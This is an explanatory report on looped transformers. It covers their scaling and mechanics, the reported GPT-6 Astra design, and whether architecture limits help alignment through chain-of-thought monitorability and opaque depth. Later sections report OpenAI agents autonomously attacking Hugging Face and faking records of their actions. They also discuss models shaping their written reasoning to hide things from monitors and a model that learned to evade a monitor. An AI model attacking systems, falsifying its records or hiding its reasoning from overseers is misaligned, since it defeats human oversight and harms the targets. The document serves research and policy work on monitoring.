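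Loopie runs its layers only twice because the benefit of further passes fell quickly. Gao and colleagues compared models that ran their layers N times with models that had N times as many separate layers, and looping did best relative to separate layers at N = 2. Each extra pass also uses compute that could go towards a wider model or more training data.

They matched Loopie to its untied rival by measured training time instead of by counting operations. The rival was their own copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 48 layers and hidden states of 2,048 entries. They started with 24 layers of the same width, each run twice. This design does the same amount of arithmetic but needs only half the memory for intermediate results, so each chip could process twice as many sequences at once and worked more efficiently. They spent the time saved on a bigger model, with 27 layers and hidden states of 2,304 entries.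 A training step then took about as long as one for the rival, although Loopie did about 1.42 times as much arithmetic:

(27 × 2 × 2,304²) / (48 × 2,048²) ≈ 1.42.

Loopie trailed at first, overtook the untied model after about 600 billion tokens and was still ahead when the comparison ended at 800 billion. Smaller Loopie models also beat their rivals at four sizes. The comparison is fair, and the result encouraging, for a company that pays for chips by the hour. It is weaker evidence about inductive bias, because Loopie did more arithmetic and had wider layers. The published result is also a single average over eight benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, common sense or reading, so it doesn't show whether Loopie gained on reasoning and lost on recall.

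The finished model's scores don't settle this either. Loopie scored higher than the original Qwen3-30B-A3B on AIME 2024 (92.1% against 90.1%) but lower on MMLU (81.3% against 85.8%) and BBH (82.3% against 86.6%). The AIME and MMLU scores fit the familiar pattern of better reasoning and weaker factual recall, but the BBH score doesn't, because BBH also tests reasoning. The two models also had different training data, and Loopie's included two trillion tokens of instructions and worked problems after its main training.

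### What an extra pass is worth in layers

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured how many separate layers a repeated layer can replace. They trained 116 models, each with 20 layer applications. Four layers always ran once, and a block in the middle supplied the other 16 applications. They fitted the results with the formula

loss = E + A(N₁ + rᵠN₂)⁻ᵅ + BD⁻ᵝ,

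where N₁, N₂, r and D mean the same as before and the other letters are constants. If φ were 1, running a block r times would be as good as having r different blocks. If φ were 0, extra passes would add nothing. The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.53.

| Passes | Layers in the block | Worth, in separate blocks | Compute, in separate blocks | Loss at the largest budget |
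|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.0 | 1 | 2.311 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.340 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.9 | 4 | 2.362 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.6 | 8 | 2.403 |

By this formula, the second pass through a four-layer block is equivalent to adding about 1.5 layers, the third about 1.1 and the fourth about 0.9, though each pass takes as much compute as four layers. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes therefore predicts text about as well as an untied model with 580 million, but needs as much training compute as an untied model with a billion.

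The exchange rate depends on how the looped model works. When gradients flowed through only the later half of the passes, a common way to save compute, φ fell to 0.38. When the model carried two parallel hidden states from pass to pass and learned how to mix them, φ rose to 0.65. (The untied models did not get this second improvement, which might have helped them too.)

Loss on ordinary text could hide an advantage in reasoning, because predicting text takes a lot of factual knowledge. Schwethelm and colleagues therefore tested different kinds of task separately. Looped models trailed untied ones most on factual recall and less on questions about a given text. On maths problems and reasoning primitives, the differences were no larger than those between repeated runs of the same model. Schwethelm and colleagues also trained a larger pair of models, one looped and one untied, with about 20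 times as much compute. The looped model's loss was 0.081 higher on factual questions and practically the same on reasoning primitives, where it was 0.005 lower.

Saunshi and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. Adding depth to a four-layer model by looping it raised its accuracy on reasoning primitives 1.19 times as fast as adding separate layers did. The results may disagree partly because Schwethelm and colleagues measured the loss on the right answer instead of accuracy. Their models were also small and trained on general educational web text.

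Results from Kapl and colleagues suggest that the design of the loop matters too. In their larger models, running twelve layers twice instead of once raised accuracy on reasoning primitives by about six points, but the model did worse on factual questions and maths problems despite using twice the compute. Another model, also with twelve distinct layers, looped only the middle four layers, running them four times. It kept most of the gain on reasoning primitives, nearly matched the unlooped model on factual questions and beat it on maths problems.

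Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) asked in *Parcae* whether extra compute for a model of fixed size should go to more passes or more data. They found that both should grow together, with ten times the compute calling for about 2.5 times as many passes and six times as many tokens. The product exceeds ten because only the middle third of the layers repeats and many passes skip the gradient calculation. At the smallest budgets, an unlooped model trained with the same compute on more data did better on a set of standard benchmarks, but the looped model overtook it as the budget grew.

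This doesn't contradict the estimate by Schwethelm and colleagues, because Prairie and colleagues kept the unlooped model the same size. When a model has to stay small, looping can be a better use of compute than training on more data, even if adding layers would be better than looping. A Parcae model with 770 million parameters and eight passes nearly matched an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion, scoring 25.1 against 25.5 on those benchmarks. But the smaller model needs roughly twice as much compute per token as the larger one, because the eight passes more than triple its number of layer applications.

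Prairie and colleagues also found that extra passes after training soon stopped helping, as the loss levelled off near the number of passes used in training. The looped maze networks kept solving larger problems when they ran for longer, but these language models have not shown the same ability.

### What the models do in their loops

Looped language models mostly seem to repeat the usual work of a transformer on each pass. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared Huginn, Ouro, a Parcae model and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model.

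Ordinary transformers tend to process text in stages. Some layers, often early ones, mix information from many tokens, the middle layers build a representation of the text, and the last layers refine the prediction of the next token. Each pass through Ouro or Parcae resembled a complete run through a comparable ordinary model, although a looped model could in principle spread these stages over all its passes. In the converted Llama, the opening and closing layers handled the first and last stages, and the loop repeated the middle ones. Huginn's attention patterns did not resemble those of any ordinary model, which Blayney and colleagues attribute to how it rescales its hidden states at every layer.

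The repetition can be wasteful. Ouro has no separate closing layers, so each pass ends with a hidden state close to a prediction of the next token. The early layers of the next pass then have to turn that state back into a usable form.

In Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama, the hidden states also settled quickly. Each layer reached its own fixed state, and every later pass repeated the same cycle. Ouro never settled, which fits its falling scores beyond four passes. To test the link between settling and accuracy, Blayney and colleagues trained small Parcae models that differed in how much of the old hidden state each pass kept. Models that kept a quarter stayed accurate well beyond the number of passes used in training, while those that kept all of it got worse.

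These patterns fit refinement better than search. A network that searched the eight-hop puzzle one hop at a time would have to attend to a new edge at every pass, but in the language models, each layer's attention pattern stayed much the same from one pass to the next. This comparison averages over many attention heads and problems, so it could miss a few heads whose attention changes. Huginn sometimes changes its leading answer between passes, but the accuracy of probes trained to read its answers to science questions levelled off after about ten passes. Once the states have settled, further passes can't examine new candidates.

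### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

The largest model reported to use looping is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Two days before the release, *The Information* reported that Astra used recurrent depth. According to *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and other researchers criticised the report for causing undue alarm among safety researchers. They said that OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's written reasoning legible, which amounts to confirming that Astra loops to some extent. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later.

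Pachocki also said that the computation graph of OpenAI's most advanced models, including Astra, was at most twice as deep as GPT-4's, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report. A model could reach that depth by running a stack as deep as GPT-4's twice, by looping a few layers many times, or mostly by adding separate layers. The limit rules out anything like Huginn's 16-fold increase in depth, unless Astra stores far fewer layers than GPT-4.

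OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the grid puzzles used to test small recursive networks. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) notes that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. On broader indexes from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, Raschka found Astra at the frontier but not far ahead.

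The leap on ARC-AGI-3 can't be confidently credited to looping, even though small looped networks did well on earlier versions of the benchmark, because Astra and its predecessor differ in much more than their architecture. OpenAI attributes the new model to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and any of these could have raised the scores. Astra also reasons in writing, so it may have done any search the puzzles needed in text. To measure what looping contributed, OpenAI would have to train an untied model on the same data with the same compute, then compare it with Astra with written reasoning switched off in both.

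## Is the choice of architecture a useful lever for alignment?

Developers settle a model's architecture before they train it, so a safety rule about architecture could take effect before a dangerous model exists. Researchers give two reasons for limiting recurrence. Recurrence might make training more likely to produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that searches internally for outputs that score well on an objective of its own. It also lets a model reason for longer without writing anything down, which leaves less for people to monitor. These reasons can justify different rules, because a network without recurrence can still search, and a recurrent network can do a lot of unwritten reasoning that isn't search.

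### What makes a mesa-optimizer more likely

Hubinger and colleagues worry about mesa-optimizers because training only checks a network's outputs. Suppose a network learns to solve mazes in which every exit is red. Searching for exits and searching for red squares then get the same score, so the score doesn't lead gradient descent to favour either. In a maze with a blue exit and a red square in a corner, a network that searches for red would competently plan a route to the red square instead of the exit.

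Their 2019 paper lists conditions that make such a network more likely. One is variety in the task, which they illustrate with a simple model. Training supplies P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the number of remaining possibilities, and the task contains N kinds of situation with nothing in common. If training prepares a response to each kind, each receives P/N bits. If it first spends x bits on building a search procedure that contributes f(x) bits in every situation, each kind receives

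(P − x)/N + f(x).

As an invented example, let P be 1,000 bits, and let a search procedure use 400 of them and contribute 20 bits to each kind of situation. With ten kinds of situation, prepared responses alone provide 100 bits for each, while search provides 60 + 20 = 80. With 100 kinds, prepared responses alone provide 10 bits for each, and search provides 6 + 20 = 26. Search provides more whenever N, the number of kinds, is above 20.

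The model has no term for architecture, but the argument about weight sharing implies that search needs fewer bits in a looped network. If a loop cut the number from 400 to 100, training would favour search whenever N was above 5, instead of above 20. Architecture would then decide the outcome for tasks with between 5 and 20 kinds of situation, and would make no difference for more varied ones. Large language models, the systems that cause the most concern, meet an enormous variety of situations, so if the model is right, the choice between looped and untied layers matters least for them. However, the model assumes that training allocates its effort optimally, which the failures on larger graphs give reason to doubt.

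For search to develop, the network must also be large enough to hold a search procedure, and gradient descent must be able to reach one through small changes that mostly improve the score. A bias towards simple solutions favours search, because a short procedure can replace a long list of stored responses, but a penalty on running time discourages search, because stored responses are quicker to use.

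Hubinger and colleagues also point to statefulness, the ability to store intermediate results while running. Many optimization algorithms depend on it, so recurrent networks and networks with external memory may learn to search more readily than stateless ones. Engineers could build an optimization procedure into the architecture, so that the network would gain less from learning its own.

The evidence that internal search depends on statefulness is mixed. DRC, the Sokoban network, carries a memory from move to move and learned to grow and prune routes. But Leela looks ahead in chess without loops or memory, and the untied transformers of Saparov and colleagues merged paths on small graphs. A language model that writes out its reasoning can use that text as memory, so banning recurrence would not make it stateless. Building optimization into a network also leaves room for a mistaken objective.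 Li and colleagues built the weighing of candidates into InfiLoop, but the network still had to learn which boards to rate highly.

### Search without a bad goal, and harm without search

A network can search for what its developers want. DRC finds routes that take boxes to the target squares, as it was rewarded for doing in training. In the maze example, the same search procedure could serve either objective, and the colours of the training exits would influence which objective the network learned. Training on more varied mazes would address this more directly than changing the architecture.

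A network that doesn't search isn't necessarily safe either. In the eight-hop puzzle, a network that counts edges can pick the wrong node without having any objective of its own. Leela's bias toward quiet moves overrode winning moves that its look-ahead supported. But search adds competence in unfamiliar situations, where rules of thumb often fail haphazardly. If a search has the wrong objective, it can find new ways to achieve it in those situations.

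Models can also plan in writing. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face, and reading their chains of thought was one of the few ways to work out what had happened, as Kahn reports. An architecture that ruled out internal search would not by itself prevent attacks of this kind.

### Redirecting a search

Some researchers see explicit search as an opportunity for alignment. If a network uses one general procedure for many problems, that procedure has to take the goal as an input. NicholasKees and janus call such a search retargetable. They think even training for a single goal would encourage this design, because a search that breaks a problem into parts has to pursue a different subgoal in each. Gradient descent may also favour it, because separate modules are easier to improve. When many parts of a network depend on one another, most changes to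 one part break something elsewhere.

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) proposes that researchers find the search procedure in a trained network and the place where it reads its goal, then insert a goal of their choosing. This would work only if the network had learned a general search, kept the goal separate from the search, and had an internal concept close to what people want.

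In the eight-hop puzzle, a network that searches outward compares the nodes it reaches with the goal, node 8. If researchers replaced its representation of node 8 with that of node y, the same procedure would find y instead. They couldn't redirect a network that counts edges in this way, because it doesn't represent a goal that they could replace.

Experiments have only partly succeeded in redirecting a network's search. Bush and colleagues redirected the Sokoban player by editing its planned route, but this changed one plan, not the goal. To change the goal, they would have had to make the network treat a different square as a target. Goals may also be harder to locate in a more general search. Almost any long journey involves booking a flight and getting to the airport, so much of the planning doesn't depend on the destination. NicholasKees and janus expect general search to include a lot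 of planning that doesn't depend on the goal, and they don't know what form a learned goal would take.

If redirection became practical, developers might prefer architectures that favour search. A looped block would be a natural place to look for the search procedure, because every pass uses the same weights. But researchers have not established that Huginn's loop searches, so this is not yet a good reason to choose an architecture.

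### How much a model can work out between written words

The argument about visibility does not depend on search. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, recommended reading models' written reasoning for signs of intent to misbehave. They called the method imperfect and possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how development decisions affect it.

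The transformer's architecture gives the method some support. While an ordinary transformer produces one token, information can only move upward through the layers. A result from the last layer can reach the first only through the text, so the model has to write down part of any sufficiently long chain of reasoning. A loop in the architecture lets results return to earlier layers without being written down.

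Brown-Cohen and colleagues devised opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent operations between readable steps, to quantify this argument. They suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures so that people can still follow a model's reasoning by reading it.

The definition needs a rule for what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues set three requirements:

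- Training must first have taught the model to produce material that people can understand, such as text or code, at that point in the computation.
- Developers must not have extended the model's vocabulary with symbols that lack such meanings.
- Developers must not have altered the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't disqualify a chain of thought, even if it makes the text hard to follow. Developers can therefore work out the depth before training begins, but they can't tell from the result how clear the reasoning will be.

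For a standard transformer with L layers, hidden states of d entries and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues estimate

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. If d is 4,096 and S is 131,072, each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 operations. The table applies this to several models with layers of that size.

| Model | Layer applications between readable steps | Opaque serial depth |
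|---|---|---|
| 60 untied layers | 60 | 4,920 |
| 60 layers, looped twice | 120 | 9,840 |
| 120 untied layers | 120 | 9,840 |
| 60 layers, looped 16 times | 960 | 78,720 |
| 60 layers, 1,000 steps of hidden-state feedback | 60,000 | 4,920,000 |
| 60 layers, 1,000 written tokens of reasoning | 60 | 4,920 |

The last two models apply the same number of layers in sequence, but one of them outputs a readable token after every 60 layers. The untied model with 120 layers has the same opaque depth as the 60-layer model looped twice, so by this measure, sharing weights does no harm in itself. Loops matter because they add depth without adding weights to store. To match 16 loops, an untied model would have to store 960 layers.

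Open models have not become much deeper in recent years, and according to Sheffield and colleagues, none that reasons in writing has an opaque depth above 17,000. They estimate that even doubling the depth through looping would match years of ordinary growth in depth. Other architectural choices can reduce depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 operations for a mixture-of-experts model that uses 11 billion parameters at a time, compared with 11,268 for Google's dense 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

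Counting loops can miss a larger change, which is letting different passes share the stored record that attention reads. Huginn's developers also proposed a version that does this. An early pass at one token could then use the result of a late pass at the previous token, so the unreadable chain of computation would grow with every token, no matter how few loops the model ran.

Depth limits how much unwritten reasoning a network can do, but doesn't show that it does any. For example, extra passes barely improved Huginn's mathematics. Limited depth also doesn't rule out every long search. A 60-layer network with enough memory can use Merrill and Sabharwal's parallel construction to decide connectivity in a graph of about two million nodes. A limit on depth matters mainly for problems without such a parallel method, which probably include optimal planning under uncertainty.

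### The dispute over Astra

On September 1, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that Astra's use of recurrent depth would leave less of its thinking visible. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher and one of Sheffield's co-authors, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes the alarm that followed. "Neuralese" is a popular name for reasoning in hidden states that people can't read.

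Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, explains the concern in a longer statement quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The investigators had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. The agents had faked the records of some of their actions, and with more hidden reasoning they could have built an elaborate false account without leaving signs of it in the text. Greenblatt accepted that Astra seemed to use only limited recurrence. He was more worried that developers would extend the technique until models reasoned almost entirely in hidden states.

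Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied about four hours after the report appeared and gave the limit of twice GPT-4's depth. He wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting, and said that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring written reasoning and was working to strengthen it. Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, and so did Greenblatt.

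Other researchers argued that a few loops per token are very different from unlimited hidden reasoning. One, posting as xuan, compared Astra's loops to having somewhat more layers, and said that around a hundred forward passes before each token would be more worrying. In the example above, a second pass through 60 layers adds 4,920 operations, while 1,000 steps of hidden-state feedback add almost five million. A model with twice GPT-4's depth still has to write down much of its reasoning. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the news very bad if true, but he welcomed Pachocki's clarification.

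But the comparison with GPT-4 may understate the change. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. Astra could therefore be two or three times as deep as the models it replaced.

Several critics told Kahn they were less concerned about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to help set an industry-wide standard. Tomek Korbak, the position paper's lead author and then an OpenAI employee, hoped that laboratories would jointly commit never to train a frontier-scale recurrent model, though he did not count Astra as one. Greenblatt and OpenAI's researchers thus agreed that extensive hidden reasoning would be dangerous. It was unclear whether companies would keep hidden reasoning limited if more of it made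 models more capable.

### Why written reasoning is becoming less informative

OpenAI began publishing tests of monitorability after the position paper. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

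Astra's system card, the safety document released with the model, reports a test of how often models could shape their written reasoning on request. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. A model that can control its reasoning this well might also be able to hide things from a monitor that reads it.

OpenAI attributed the decline to greater intelligence, not architecture. Korbak reported that Astra's control over its reasoning had grown during reinforcement learning, and that across several generations of models, such control was closely related to how much the models could do without writing out their reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* replies that the decline was too large to fit the trend. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve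 mathematics problems that take a person about 30 minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor* puts the figure expected from Astra's general ability at 5 to 9 minutes. But UK AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the institute's estimate.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gave architecture a larger role than the company's first statements had. It found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as does lower perplexity (better prediction of text). Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase a model's control over its reasoning. Pachocki, a co-author, had said in September that monitoring was getting harder for reasons that did not depend on architecture. Both positions can be true if architecture is only one of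 several causes, but the study weakens the case for ignoring it.

Better text prediction would make models harder to monitor even if developers never used a loop. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers evidence that models with lower perplexity can consistently do more without writing out their reasoning. Lower perplexity is a central aim of language model training, so a ban on loops would at best slow the loss of visibility. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

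Training can also make written reasoning less revealing, even if the architecture stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues advise companies to be cautious about training on the content of the reasoning, and to consider avoiding it entirely, because it can make a model harder to monitor.

A model with less visible reasoning does not necessarily behave worse. Korbak described Astra as better aligned than OpenAI's earlier models, although it was less monitorable. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes the claim that Astra was better aligned, arguing that part of OpenAI's evidence came from reading Astra's reasoning, which had become a less reliable guide. To isolate the effect of looping on behaviour, a developer would have to train a looped and an untied model in the same way and compare their behaviour in tests that neither could detect.

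### Limits on depth and other options

A ban on loops looks like a weak way to prevent internal search. In several experiments, untied networks learned to look ahead, merge paths or plan, and the advantage of looped networks often depended on the learning rate or the training data. A limit on opaque depth has a clearer purpose, because models would still need to write down long serial reasoning. It would also treat looped and untied models alike and cover hidden-state feedback, which a ban on loops might miss.

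Developers would probably lose little from such a limit at present. Looping mainly saves parameters and memory. Schwethelm and colleagues estimate that a larger untied model would predict text better than a looped one for the same computing power. Loopie did gain from running each layer twice at equal training time, but the benefit of further passes fell quickly. A limit of around twice GPT-4's depth would allow such designs, and developers may accept it more readily now than after someone finds a way to make much deeper loops worthwhile.

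Competition is the main obstacle to keeping depth low. If deeper models work better, each company will have a reason to build slightly deeper ones than its rivals, even though all of them benefit from being able to read what models are thinking. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that low depth is unlikely to last without an explicit agreement or public commitments. It adds that developers could not race very far if their systems became too unreliable to use without monitoring, but that this limit might come too late. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher quoted in the essay, thinks shared limits should be in everyone's interest, but calls agreeing on them "a non-trivial problem" and warns that time may be short. Astra's system card includes a promise not to accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new evidence that alignment holds up in new situations, but it doesn't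 specify the limit.

Outsiders could not check a limit on depth without some access to the architecture. Sheffield and colleagues propose that companies report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, which would reveal less about the design and reduce disagreement over how to count. According to Constantin, an EU code of practice turns the position paper's request for monitorability reports into a filing to the EU's AI Office. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) calls for mandatory safety standards, which independent auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Auditors could confirm the number of layer applications from the model's code. They would also have to look for hidden memories and for agents that exchange hidden states, since either can carry unreadable reasoning past the end of a forward pass.

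Another option is to allow more depth but make the intermediate states readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) studies a Google model that revises its text over several steps and passes hidden states between them. Sheffield and colleagues say the study's researchers could often work out what these states encoded. However, the study warns that different architectures, or a lot of outcome-based reinforcement learning, could make such states much harder to read.

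Translating every hidden state into text may not solve the problem easily either. Natural language autoencoders learn to describe a hidden state in words and reconstruct it from the description. If developers trained a model to reason through such descriptions and the reconstruction was nearly perfect, the words could become a code for the hidden state. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count this design as opaque, even though it produces text at every step.

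Developers can also change training and leave the architecture alone. The simplest measure is to avoid training on the content of written reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, instead propose an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, which is how much reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

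information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning.

The method needs no monitor and no examples labelled as good or bad, so it doesn't directly teach a model to evade a particular monitor. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, each for a different reason. Training had shortened the first model's reasoning, the second had learned to evade a monitor, and the third had been trained on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without these problems, the reasoning also became more useful for predicting unsafe answers.

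This approach could work with looped and untied models, but it rewards reasoning that predicts the output, even if that reasoning doesn't explain it. A model could score well by stating its answer early and leaving out how it reached that answer.
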